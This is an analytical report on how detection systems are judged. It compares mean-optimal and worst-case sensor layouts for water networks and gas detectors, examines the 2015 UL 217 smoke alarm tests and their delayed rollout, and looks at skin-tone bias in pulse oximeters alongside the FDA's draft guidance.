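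| Network | Sensors | Events | Mean-optimal layout: mean / worst | Worst-case layout: mean / worst | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 105 | 143 / 1,249 | 162 / 605 | 2.8% |
| Medium | 20 | 1,621 | 685 / 4,902 | 869 / 3,490 | 11.5% |
| Large | 20 | 9,705 | 320 / 4,780 | 463 / 3,079 | 7.8% |

The break-even share for the medium-sized network falls to 5.5% with the better worst-case layout, which has a mean of 768. Watson and colleagues found a similar improvement on the small network, where a layout with the same worst case has a mean of 148 and reduces the break-even share to 0.7%. Nobody has shown that the worst-case layouts for the two larger networks are the best possible, and a better layout could only lower the share at which the mean-optimal layout stops being the best choice.

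On the large network, the layout that minimises the tail average is the best choice when attacks make up between 3.9% and 9.6% of events. The mean-optimal layout does better below that range, and the worst-case layout does better above it. The tail-average layout is a compromise between the two, with a mean of 343 and a worst case of 4,219. On the other two networks, it is never the best choice once the worst-case layouts are improved.

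Suppose a utility expects an accident every 10 years and an attack at the worst point every 100 years, so that the share of events that are attacks, $e$, is 1/11, or about 9%. On the medium-sized network, the expected number of people sickened per event is about 1,068 with the mean-optimal layout, 1,119 with the first worst-case layout and 1,016 with the better worst-case layout. A utility that compared only the first two would wrongly conclude that protecting against attacks increases the expected number of people sickened.

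The break-even share counts only attackers who find the worst point. If half of attackers find it and the rest choose at random, attacks must make up about 24% of events in total before the first worst-case layout is better. The calculation also treats accidents as equally likely everywhere. If they happen mostly at a few old pipes and the utility knows which, it can design a layout that does better against accidents, so it may take more attacks to justify giving that layout up.

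Few utilities have experienced enough attacks to estimate $e$ from records, but they may not need a precise figure. A utility has reason to give up the mean-optimal layout only if attacks at the worst point could exceed 1 in 140 events on the small network, or about 1 in 25 on the large one. For airport baggage scanners, $e$ may be close to 1.

Monitors can also break down, or an attacker can sabotage them. *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, allows for both when it applies SATURATE to monitors that look for computer viruses spreading through a network.

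### When the frequencies are uncertain

Many hazards are accidents whose frequency nobody knows well, but that alone does not rule out minimising mean harm. Suppose an engineer thinks that a valve leaks either once in 10 years or once in 1,000 years, and considers both equally likely. The expected frequency is (0.1 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.0505 a year, or about once in 20 years. Expected harm is proportional to frequency, so the engineer can use this figure to minimise the mean. An engineer who instead guesses a middle value of once in 100 years understates the risk by a factor of five, but can fix this by improving the estimate without changing the criterion.

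The tail average is useful when engineers can say how far off their assumed frequencies might be but can't assign odds to the errors. Suppose any event might be up to 20 times as frequent as they assume. To find the highest possible mean, they give the worst event 20 times its assumed share, do the same for the next worst, and continue until the shares add up to 100%. With 1,621 events assumed to be equally likely, the total reaches 100% after about 81 events, or 5% of them. The highest possible mean is therefore the tail average over the worst 5%.

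The same reasoning leads to averaging over the worst 20% of events if the frequencies might be wrong by a factor of five, and to using only the single worst event if they might be wrong by any amount. Choosing the size of the tail therefore means deciding how far to trust the frequencies. On the medium-sized water network, the layout that minimises the tail average reduces this highest possible mean by 15%, from 2,953 to 2,508 people sickened. If the original frequencies were right, 10% more people would fall ill with this layout than with the mean-optimal one.

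In a process plant, planning for the worst cases can worsen average performance much less. Legg (2013), in *Stochastic Programming Approaches for the Placement of Gas Detectors in Process Facilities*, used three sets of simulated gas leaks based on a real facility. He first found the lowest achievable tail average, which is the mean detection time over the worst 5% of leaks in the first two sets and the worst 20% in the smaller third set. Among the layouts that achieved it, he then chose the one with the lowest mean detection time over all leaks. The table compares these layouts with ones that minimise the overall mean alone.

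| Simulated leaks | Detectors | Mean detection time | Longest detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 50 | 33.2 s → 34.6 s | 110.5 s → 81.0 s |
| 314 | 30 | 17.29 s → 17.32 s | 518.5 s → 518.5 s |
| 145 | 55 | 17.99 s → 18.04 s | 26.2 s → 25.2 s |

In the first set, switching from the mean-optimal layout to the tail-average layout cut the longest detection time by 27% and raised the mean by 4%. The number of leaks that took more than 65 seconds to detect fell from 12 to 6. If the leak that the mean-optimal layout detects last made up more than about 4% of all leaks, the tail-average layout would also have the shorter mean detection time. With 270 equally likely leaks, each makes up about 0.4%, so that leak would have to be roughly 12 times as frequent as assumed.

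The second set contains a leak that no possible detector position could catch in less than 518.5 seconds. Every layout therefore has a worst case at least that long, so an engineer who minimised the worst case alone would learn nothing about where to place the detectors. Layouts still differed in their tail average, and the number of leaks that took more than 18 seconds to detect fell from eight to five.

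Detection time is only a proxy for harm, since a large leak detected after 30 seconds may be more dangerous than a small one detected after 100. Legg notes that engineers could use cloud size or the number of people affected instead. His formulas also don't account for detectors being out of service. Liu and Laird (2017), in *A global stochastic programming approach for the optimal placement of gas detectors*, propose a method that accounts for this, with a different failure rate for each detector.

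The number of sensors also affects how much the frequencies matter. *Design of Monitoring Systems for Contaminant Detection in Water Networks* tested different ways of weighting contaminations. The weights strongly affected how well layouts of 10 or 25 sensors performed, but they mattered much less with 100 sensors. This result comes from one network, and the number of sensors at which the weights matter less may differ in others.

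### Leaks that nobody simulated

All four criteria can leave a corner of the plant without detectors if no simulated leak reaches it. Leaks are easy to leave out because simulating one can take hours or days of computing.

Legg required a detector within a few metres of every possible detector position, and minimised the mean detection time subject to that. This made the mean detection time for the simulated leaks 8% to 19% longer. A layout that ignored the simulations and spread its detectors as evenly as possible did far worse. It missed about a fifth of the first set of leaks, although its detectors were closer together than Legg's rule required. Geographic coverage targets have the same weakness.

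In *Optimal Placement of Gas Detectors in Process Facilities Using Conditional-Value-At-Risk*, Legg, Benavides-Serrano and colleagues (2012) designed detector layouts from some of the simulated leaks and tested them on the rest, to see how the layouts would perform on leaks that the designer hadn't considered. The layout that combined simulations with a distance limit performed significantly better than the one that minimised the mean alone and the one based only on spacing. But the test leaks came from the same set of simulations, so the experiment shows how well a layout handles new examples of leaks that engineers already thought to model, not how it would handle a kind of leak that they had overlooked.

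## What requiring every fire type cost and gained in smoke alarms

Smouldering and flaming fires both happen in ordinary homes, and fire researchers have long known that each of the two main kinds of smoke alarm is slower to detect one of them. US safety rules used to accept this. In 2015, the American safety organisation UL published a new edition of UL 217, its standard for home smoke alarms. The new edition requires every alarm to detect both kinds of fire early and to stay silent while someone broils hamburgers. Laboratory tests from before and after the change show much of the benefits and drawbacks of the stricter minimum.

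### Two sensors with opposite weaknesses

An ionization alarm contains a tiny radioactive source that charges the air between two metal plates, so a small current flows. Smoke particles capture some of the charge and weaken the current, and the alarm sounds when the current drops far enough. A photoelectric alarm shines a beam of light through a dark chamber, away from a light sensor. Smoke entering the chamber scatters some of the light onto the sensor.

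A flaming fire gives off many very small particles, while a smouldering fire gives off fewer, larger ones. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) explain in *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* that an ionization sensor's response roughly follows the combined diameter of all the particles in a volume of air. If a particle one micrometre wide broke up into 1,000 particles a tenth as wide, the mass of smoke would stay the same, but the combined diameter would rise from 1 micrometre to 100. An ionization sensor would therefore respond much more strongly, but a photoelectric sensor would respond less, because particles much smaller than the wavelength of light scatter very little of it.

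Ionization alarms have the more serious weakness. *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* (Cleary, 2016) describes experiments in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, burned furniture and mattresses in the early 2000s. Ionization alarms typically took much longer than photoelectric alarms to respond to smouldering fires, while photoelectric alarms took only a little longer to respond to flaming ones. Either kind gave enough warning to save lives in many fires if properly installed and maintained.

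Older editions of UL 217 already included flaming and smouldering test fires, but the minimum for each was low enough that both ionization and photoelectric alarms could pass, even though each was slower to detect one type of fire. NIST and the national fire alarm code, NFPA 72, recommended installing both kinds of alarm, or one that combines the two sensors. This was only advice, and households that bought only an ionization alarm still had slow detection of smouldering fires.

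Two findings made the old minimum look too low. UL found that smoke from polyurethane foam, the usual padding in modern sofas and mattresses, differs from the smoke in its existing test fires. NIST's *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)* reports that the average time available to escape a flaming fire had fallen from 17 minutes in the 1970s tests to three minutes, which makes a short delay in the alarm matter much more.

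### The tests added in 2015

The new tests measure smoke by obscuration, the percentage of light that one foot of smoky air blocks.

- **Flaming foam.** The alarm must sound by the time obscuration reaches 5% per foot.
- **Smouldering foam.** The alarm must sound by 12% per foot.
- **Broiling hamburgers.** The alarm must not sound at or below 1.5% per foot.

When smoke blocks 5% of light per foot, about 60% of the light from a lamp 10 feet away gets through. At 12% per foot, 28% gets through, and at 1.5% per foot, 86% does.

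Neither ionization nor photoelectric sensors measure obscuration directly. If they did, an alarm set to sound at 3% obscuration in any kind of smoke would pass all three tests. When Cleary toasted bread, the particles set off ionization alarms while blocking almost no light. A photoelectric alarm sensitive enough to detect the fine smoke of a flaming fire may likewise respond to thin smoke from cooking.

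The standard doesn't prescribe a sensor. Cleary prefers this to requiring particular technologies because it lets manufacturers look for designs that do better than either existing one.

### How 45 older models performed

To find out how demanding the new tests were, Cleary ran them on 45 models from seven manufacturers, nearly all bought in shops between November 2015 and January 2016. He put one alarm of each model through each test three times. In the table, a model passes a test if it met the limit in all three runs.

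| Sensors | Models | Passed smouldering | Passed flaming | Passed both fires | Passed hamburgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoelectric | 14 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Photoelectric and carbon monoxide | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Photoelectric and heat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ionization | 14 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Ionization and carbon monoxide | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ionization and photoelectric | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
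| All | 45 | 29 | 21 | 6 | 5 |

No model passed all three tests. The six that passed both fire tests sounded too early in every run of the hamburger test, and the five that passed the hamburger test each failed every run of one of the fire tests.

The one photoelectric model that failed the smouldering test didn't respond in any of the room tests. Cleary concludes that it would not have met any recent edition of the standard, so its failure is weak evidence about photoelectric alarms in general. Cleary sensibly doesn't count the model's silence during cooking as an advantage in the table.

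Small changes to the limits would have changed which models failed. If alarms had until 7% obscuration to detect the flaming fire, eight of the 14 photoelectric models would have passed instead of none. If the smouldering limit had been 16% instead of 12%, seven ionization models would have passed instead of three. Five of the others would still have failed every run, which fits the earlier finding that ionization alarms have the more serious weakness. The smouldering results for ionization alarms are less certain than the rest. The smoke in Cleary's smouldering fires fell outside the range that UL 217 allows, so he judged these alarms by the current in a reference ionization chamber instead of by obscuration.

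The hamburger test also excluded the models that detected fires best. Cleary tried stricter limits of 3% for the flaming fire and 8% for the smouldering one. Only four models met both limits in every run. Three of them were combined alarms, and all four failed the hamburger test. He warns that manufacturers may find it hard to design alarms that pass the hamburger test and still detect the foam fires as well as the combined alarms did. Some households that had followed the old advice might therefore replace their alarm with one that detects fires more slowly.

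### Why the standard includes a cooking test

More sensitive smoke alarms also give more false alarms, usually called nuisance alarms, mostly from cooking. In NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, Mensch says that "cooking is almost a fire" and that people who get repeated nuisance alarms tend to disable their devices, which then detect no fires of any kind.

Combined alarms can cause more nuisance alarms than other kinds. In a study that Cleary summarises, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) monitored alarms near the kitchens of nine households for 30 days. All kinds responded to cooking, but combined alarms tended to respond most often. Moving an alarm from 1.5 to 6 metres away from the stove reduced nuisance alarms considerably. However, Cleary and Chernovsky (2013) found that in a kitchen fire, the alarm farthest from the kitchen might leave people less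 than two minutes to escape.

A rough calculation shows how quickly disabled alarms could cancel the benefit of better detection. UL's *Characterization of Smoke Alarm Nuisance Sources from Cooking Scenarios* reports that deaths were twice as high in homes without a working smoke alarm as in homes with one. The calculation assumes that the risk of death in a fire is also twice as high without a working alarm, and that the alarm alone accounts for the difference. Homes without working alarms probably differ in other ways, so the true benefit of an alarm may be smaller.

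Set the risk with an older working alarm at 1 and the risk without one at 2. A more sensitive alarm cuts the risk by a share $g$ for people who keep it, but a share $q$ of households disable it because of nuisance alarms. If everyone had kept the older alarm, the two alarms lead to equal numbers of deaths when

$$(1-q)(1-g) + 2q = 1, \quad \text{or} \quad q = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

If the new alarm cut the risk by 10% for households that kept it working, the benefit would disappear once about 9% of households disabled it. Requiring early detection of both types of fire without limiting nuisance alarms could therefore have increased deaths.

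One cooking test gives little protection against this. Cooking particles vary greatly from one food to another, and CPSC (2017) suggested adding more foods in a later edition. Cleary considered the hamburger test demanding, since 35 of the 45 models failed it in every run. He left it to later experiments to determine whether alarms that passed would also stay silent for other foods. (CPSC (2017) states in its summary of his results that three photoelectric models passed both foam fires, but his tables show that none passed the flaming one.)

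### Cooking with the new alarms

Mensch and colleagues ran those experiments in a mock kitchen at NIST. They cooked ten foods, including bacon, toast, frozen pizza and grilled cheese sandwiches, until well done but not burnt. They cooked each food six times with the range hood off and six times with it on, for 120 tests in all. The ceiling held four new models that had passed UL 217's foam and hamburger tests and six older ones, two of each kind. The table gives the share of tests in which an alarm sounded during cooking or in the two minutes afterwards.

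| Alarms | All foods, hood on | All foods, hood off | Broiled hamburgers, hood off | Fried hamburger, hood off | Dark toast, hood off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8% | 31% | 46% | 71% | 50% |
| Older ionization | 9% | 43% | 75% | 58% | 100% |
| Older photoelectric | 8% | 12% | 17% | 25% | 0% |
| Older combined | 12% | 21% | 50% | 25% | 58% |

The type of alarm made little difference with the hood on. With the hood off, replacing an ionization alarm with a new model would on average reduce a household's nuisance alarms, but replacing a photoelectric alarm would more than double them. The new models' nuisance alarm rates also varied widely, from 17% to 52%, and the highest was slightly above the rate of either older ionization model.

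The new alarms sounded less often than ionization alarms when hamburgers were broiled, as in the official test, but more often than every older type when they were fried. Two of the new models apparently use photoelectric sensors, and each sounded in 83% of the frying tests, compared with 25% for the older photoelectric alarms. Manufacturers may have made these sensors more sensitive to pass the flaming test, then checked only that they stayed silent for a broiled hamburger. This explanation is a guess, because the tests covered only four new models with six runs per food, but one would expect this result from a standard that uses a single food.

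Even broiled hamburgers set off the new alarms in nearly half of the tests with the hood off. Obscuration averaged only 1.21% per foot when the alarms sounded, although the official test doesn't allow an alarm at or below 1.5%. Mensch and colleagues point out that their room was much smaller than the official test room and that the alarms were closer to the food. The alarms were about 6 feet from the stove, where the fire alarm code permits one only if the home's layout leaves no better place. Most homes should therefore have fewer nuisance alarms than the mock kitchen did. The averages also weight all ten foods equally, so they don't predict the rate for a family that fries bacon every morning.

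Industry accounts are more favourable. UL Solutions (2024) emphasises that manufacturers must engineer the new models to reduce nuisance alarms from cooking. Heizman and Michael, in *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements*, also list fewer nuisance alarms among the benefits for consumers. Heizman works for Kidde, which makes smoke alarms, and Michael for UL Solutions, which certifies them. The kitchen tests support the claim of fewer nuisance alarms when the new models are compared with older ionization alarms, but not when they are compared with photoelectric or combined ones.

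NIST concludes that the standard is working because the new alarms detect more kinds of fire without causing more nuisance alarms overall. The evidence that they detect more kinds of fire comes from the certification tests, since the 2024 experiments involved only cooking. Whether they cause more nuisance alarms depends on which older alarm they replace. Compared with the older combined alarms, the new ones sounded more often with the hood off and less often with it on. The new standard may have helped little or not at all in households that already had a good combined alarm. It mainly helps people who would otherwise have bought a single alarm of one kind without knowing its weakness.

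### The delays

UL published the new tests in October 2015 but didn't require the alarms it certifies to pass them until June 30, 2024. According to NEMA's *New Tests for Smoke Alarms and Detectors* (2018), the first deadline was announced in August 2016. UL then postponed it three times.

| UL's announcement | Deadline for smoke alarms |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | May 2020 |
| December 2019 | June 2021 |
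| November 2020 | June 2022 |
| December 2021 | June 2024 |

Safety officials supported the first postponement. *Industry File Review* (Lee, 2019), a letter from CPSC's staff to UL, explains that manufacturers had to redesign all their models, have each one recertified and then retool their production lines. Lee accepted a delay of about a year but asked for interim targets so that some of the better alarms would reach shops sooner. *Smoke Alarm Standards*, a Star Tribune column from around 2020, instead accused manufacturers of stalling.

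The fire alarm code's dates also had to move. The code was due to require alarms near kitchens to resist cooking smoke from 2016, but the deadline kept slipping because there were no certified products, or too few. *NFPA 72 Proposed TIA No. 1643 Final CC Ballot Results* (Depew, 2022) includes a proposal from a manufacturer, who blamed the pandemic for slow certification, to move the deadline again, from January 2023 to January 2025. One committee member, Rodger Reiswig, objected that many manufacturers already had products that met the new standard and that some other laboratories had not extended their deadlines. Another, Wayne Moore, complained that manufacturers "really need to get their act together", but voted for the change.

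A rule with only the two fire tests could have started much earlier, because six of Cleary's 45 models already passed both. But all six failed the hamburger test, so the rule would have put alarms on sale that people were more likely to disable. UL could have avoided some of the delay by requiring the smouldering test first, which 29 models passed. That would have removed most plain ionization alarms from the market but left the photoelectric ones, which were less likely to sound during cooking. Photoelectric alarms are slower to detect flaming fires, though, and people would have had to accept that for a few more years.

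The postponements will affect homes long after 2024. A smoke alarm lasts up to 10 years, so if households replace a tenth of their alarms each year, about 40% came up for replacement between the original deadline and the final one. Many of the replacements could still be the old kind, and some will remain on ceilings until 2034. Shops may also sell their remaining old stock.

### Revisions since 2015

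Later editions have kept the three tests and added a fourth. Heizman and Michael describe a test in the ninth edition in which the laboratory sets foam on fire right after cooking the hamburgers, and the alarm must respond to the fire. Without this test, a manufacturer could pass the hamburger test with software that makes the alarm less sensitive whenever someone cooks, which is also when a kitchen fire is most likely to start. The tenth edition applies the same fire tests in Canada. The test laboratory Intertek has told manufacturers to recertify their alarms to that edition by November 17, 2027 (*Standards Update Notice*).

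A tougher standard doesn't keep defective alarms out of homes. In February 2026, CPSC announced that about 11,000 photoelectric alarms sold on Amazon were being recalled because their threshold might be too high for them to sound in time (Southern Maryland News Net's *Maryland Office of the State Fire Marshal Issues Urgent Fire Alarm Recall* (2026)). The alarms were on sale until December 2025, well after UL certification began requiring the new tests. The recall notice reports no injuries.

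### The effect on deaths

NIST expects the new alarms to save lives, based on laboratory fires rather than a count of deaths. Laboratory tests can measure how much earlier an alarm sounds, but whether the extra seconds save someone depends on whether people are asleep, how fast they can move, where the fire is and whether the alarm is still on the ceiling. Researchers can't tell from the nuisance rate in a mock kitchen how many families will take their alarms down.

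Any effect will be slow to appear in national statistics. If households replace a tenth of their alarms each year, only about a quarter of alarms would be the new kind by the end of 2026, even if nobody bought old stock. The change is also smaller than the original spread of smoke alarms, when the share of US homes with an alarm rose from less than 10% in 1975 to more than 95% in 2000 and deaths in home fires halved. Even for that period, it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to alarms, because homes and habits also changed.

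Comparing deaths per fire in homes with new and old alarm models of similar age would measure the effect more directly. Investigators would have to record the alarm model after each fire and include homes where someone had disabled or removed the alarm. If they compared only working alarms, they would count the benefit of earlier detection but leave out deaths that occurred because nuisance alarms had led people to disable or remove theirs.

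## How an average hid a blind spot in pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, miss low blood oxygen more often in people with dark skin. The first reports of this appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Regulators kept accepting the devices based on an accuracy figure that pools all test subjects, which can look good even when a device is much less accurate for some of them.

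### How an oximeter estimates oxygen

A pulse oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through a finger and measures how much gets through. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, absorbs more infrared light when it holds oxygen and more red light when it doesn't. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light dips with the pulse. For each colour, the device divides the size of the dip, $\Delta I$, by the total light, $I$, and then takes the ratio:

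$$R = \frac{\Delta I_{\text{red}} / I_{\text{red}}}{\Delta I_{\text{infrared}} / I_{\text{infrared}}}$$

A higher $R$ means less oxygen. The device uses a calibration curve to convert $R$ into a saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The manufacturer obtains the curve by lowering volunteers' oxygen and comparing $R$ with the saturation measured in samples of their arterial blood.

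Skin pigment affects the reading partly because a red light source emits a band of wavelengths, and pigment absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of the longer wavelengths that remain, so the blood looks better oxygenated than it is. With a single wavelength, pigment would in theory dim $\Delta I$ and $I$ by the same proportion and cancel out. Pigment also weakens the signal, and a calibration curve based mostly on light-skinned volunteers will fit other people less well. How much each contributes to the error is uncertain.

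An oximeter acts as a detector when someone responds to a low reading. In England, COVID patients in a National Health Service (NHS) scheme for care at home were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. In HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), critical care doctor Thomas Valley said that patients with falsely normal readings might not be admitted to hospital, or might not get steroids that could save their lives.

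### What the accuracy figure conceals

The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy is the root-mean-square error, $A_{rms}$. If $s_i$ is the device's reading and $a_i$ the true saturation from a blood sample taken at the same moment, then over $n$ pairs

$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - a_i)^2}$$

Suppose 85% of readings come from people for whom the error is 2 percentage points, and 15% from people for whom it is 5. The pooled figure is

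$$\sqrt{0.85 \times 2^2 + 0.15 \times 5^2} = 2.7$$

which passes a limit of 3. The second group could make up almost 24% of readings before the device failed. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so $A_{rms}$ is stricter than a plain average, but it still lets a large group do well on behalf of a small one.

Even an $A_{rms}$ for each group would not show whether readings tend to be too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign of the error. It counts a reading that is 3 points too high, which can hide low oxygen, the same as one that is 3 points too low, which can cause a false alarm. If $b$ is the average error, or *bias*, and $\sigma$ is the random scatter around it, then $A_{rms}^2 = b^2 + \sigma^2$. The table uses invented numbers to compare two groups of patients with the same scatter of 2.5 points, assuming normally distributed errors and an alarm at 94% or below.

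| | No bias | Device reads 1.5 points high |
|---|---|---|
| $A_{rms}$ | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Missed when true saturation is 91% | 12% | 27% |
| False alarms when true saturation is 96% | 21% | 8% |

The device meets the limit of 3 in both groups, but it misses low oxygen more than twice as often in the second. The effect is like setting the alarm at 94% for the first group and 92.5% for the second.

### The evidence from patients

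In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken from the same patients within ten minutes. They used records of 1,609 patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital and 8,392 intensive care patients at 178 hospitals. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter showed an acceptable-looking 92% to 96%.

| Patients | White | Black | Pooled |
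|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 5.3% |
| 178 hospitals | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 7.3% |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation barely changed them. The figures are shares of reassuring readings that were wrong, rather than shares of low-oxygen events that the device missed. If Black patients in the study had low oxygen more often, the gap would appear even if the device worked equally well for all patients. Race is also only a rough guide to skin tone.

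Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip models from the NHS home scheme on 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units, and measured skin tone with an instrument rather than by eye. Across 11,018 pairs of measurements, the models read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on average for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin at the same true saturation.

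That small bias had a large effect on detection. For a patient at home, a reading of 94% or lower would be the signal to seek help. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the models gave such a reading in 73% to 99% of cases for lighter skin but only 38% to 92% for darker skin. Depending on the model, patients with darker skin had 2.3 to 7.1 times as many misses as patients with lighter skin. They also had fewer false alarms, as in the invented example. $A_{rms}$ showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

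The ranges overlap, so the best model for patients with darker skin detected more than the worst model did for patients with lighter skin. Choosing the right model therefore matters as much as closing the skin-tone gap within a model, although models that missed less tended to give more false alarms. The patients were much sicker than people who use these devices at home, and critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the skin-tone bias worse.

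Studies in other settings have mostly found similar results. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients on general wards. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates of missed low oxygen were 9.6% for Black patients and 5.8% for White patients, a smaller gap than in adults.

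Some studies found little or no gap. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand in which skin tone didn't affect accuracy, and another of 394 intensive care patients in which it did. Both studies relied on subjective judgments of skin tone. Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, lowered the blood oxygen of 75 healthy volunteers and found an average error of −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White ones. Barker and Wilson are senior officers of Masimo, which makes the device, and healthy volunteers don't have the poor circulation of many patients. Still, the result suggests that the size of the gap depends on the device and that good design can make it small in the laboratory.

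Subtracting the average bias for each race would not solve the problem. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that the scatter of readings also differs between racial groups. Suppose readings are normally distributed and correct on average in two groups, with a standard deviation of 2 points in one and 3 in the other. At a true saturation of 91%, about 7% of readings in the first group and 16% in the second would be above 94%.

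### From two volunteers to three groups

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most new oximeters if the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This comparison won't reveal a blind spot that both models share. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing on some volunteers with dark skin, but set no limit on how much worse the device could perform for them. The FDA's draft replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), adds such limits.

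| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | at least 10 | at least 150 |
| Paired measurements | at least 200 | at least 3,000 |
| Dark skin | at least two volunteers or 15%, whichever is more | at least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| Measuring skin tone | no set method | colour chart and instrument |
| Pooled $A_{rms}$, finger clips | 3% or less | below 3%, with 95% confidence |
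| Difference in bias between groups | no limit | below 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85%, below 1.5 above 85% |

Few manufacturers showed publicly that they had followed even the older guidance. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that 25% of summaries since 2016 contained at least one, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested a range of skin tones without saying so in the summary.

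Under the draft, testers compare each volunteer's forehead with the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale and sort volunteers into shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. They also measure the skin's lightness, $L^*$, and yellowness, $b^*$, and calculate the *individual typology angle*:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Skin counts as light if its angle is above 41° and dark if it is below −30°. At least half of the dark group should be at −50° or below, so a manufacturer can't fill that group with people near its lighter edge. The limits apply to the largest difference in bias between any two of the three groups, and to the difference in bias across a 100° change in the angle where the sensor touches the skin.

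Changing the mix of participants makes even the pooled figure a stricter test. If the group with an error of 5 points makes up 25% of readings instead of 15%, the pooled figure rises from 2.7 to 3.04, and the device fails. But the draft sets no minimum detection rate for low oxygen in any group. A device that read 2 points high for everyone, with a scatter of 2 points, would have the same error in every group and an $A_{rms}$ of 2.8. With enough volunteers, it could pass every test while missing more low oxygen in every group.

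Martin and colleagues object that 1.5 points is too generous. In their study, bias differed by no more than that between typical dark and light skin, 90° apart, yet misses differed greatly. They suggest stricter limits because patients and doctors act on fixed thresholds.

Under the draft, the packaging of a device that meets the limits on differences could also state that the device performs comparably across a wide range of skin tones. Instructions for all models should warn that skin pigmentation can affect readings, especially at very low oxygen levels, and that relying on the device alone may delay care. For devices already on the market, the FDA wants manufacturers to collect and submit data. It intends to review a submission within 30 days if only the label has changed, and to publish a list of the devices that qualify.

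These recommendations are still in draft, and the 2013 guidance remains in effect until the FDA finalizes them. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency published its plans for fiscal 2027 on October 1, 2026, and put the final oximeter guidance on its second-tier list. According to the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the agency publishes documents on that list only as resources permit.

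Even the final version may not cover many of the devices people buy for themselves. The draft excludes "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA revised its separate policy on wellness products in January 2026. Wearables that estimate oxygen saturation may now count as wellness products if they present the results in relation to sleep, exercise or similar matters, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

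### Feasibility, cost and the devices already in use

Manufacturers' own results suggest that the limits are achievable. Philips (2026) announced FDA clearance in July for a finger clip with an $A_{rms}$ of 1.6%. The clip's accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between lighter and darker skin at saturations of 85% to 100%. These figures come from a press release about laboratory tests, which gives no comparison for saturations below 85%. The FDA also expects some existing devices to meet the criteria without significant changes to hardware or software.

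The dispute is more about the cost of proving it. Testers have to lower each volunteer's oxygen and draw arterial blood about 20 times, and the draft recommends 15 times as many volunteers. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that commenters asked the FDA to justify the larger sample and to align its guidance with a new international standard then being prepared. The existing standard requires only ten people and does not mention skin tone. If the two new documents differ, a company that sells worldwide may have to run two studies.

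Clinicians have mixed views too. In a commentary summarised by Medical Brief, Michael Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn of unintended consequences unless the FDA refines it. Manufacturers of cheap oximeters could plausibly raise prices or leave the market. Hospitals with little money would then have fewer oximeters, and patients of every skin tone would be worse off.

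Few doctors want to withdraw the devices already in use. The alternative is to puncture an artery for every measurement, which is slow and painful and can't provide continuous monitoring. Valley and colleagues write that "the goal is not to abandon pulse oximetry but to understand its limits". Martin and colleagues advise doctors to give more weight to trends and other signs of illness than to a single reading, particularly for patients with darker skin.

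This amounts to accepting the blind spot on the grounds that doctors' judgment and blood tests can catch what the oximeter misses. But doctors often order an arterial blood test because the oximeter reading is low, so they may never order one if the reading is falsely normal. At home there may be no second check at all, and a breathless patient who trusts a reading of 95% could be worse off than one without an oximeter.

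### Unequal misses and total misses

Someone who cares only about total harm has good reason to want results for each group, since they show where the misses are, but would count a missed case the same whoever the patient was. In the records from 178 hospitals, 546 of the 706 falsely reassuring readings came from White patients, who far outnumbered Black patients. Lowering the rate for Black patients to the rate for White patients would have prevented about 102 of the 706 readings, or 14%. Reducing everyone's rate by a fifth would have prevented 141, but the rate for Black patients would still have been 2.7 times the rate for White patients.

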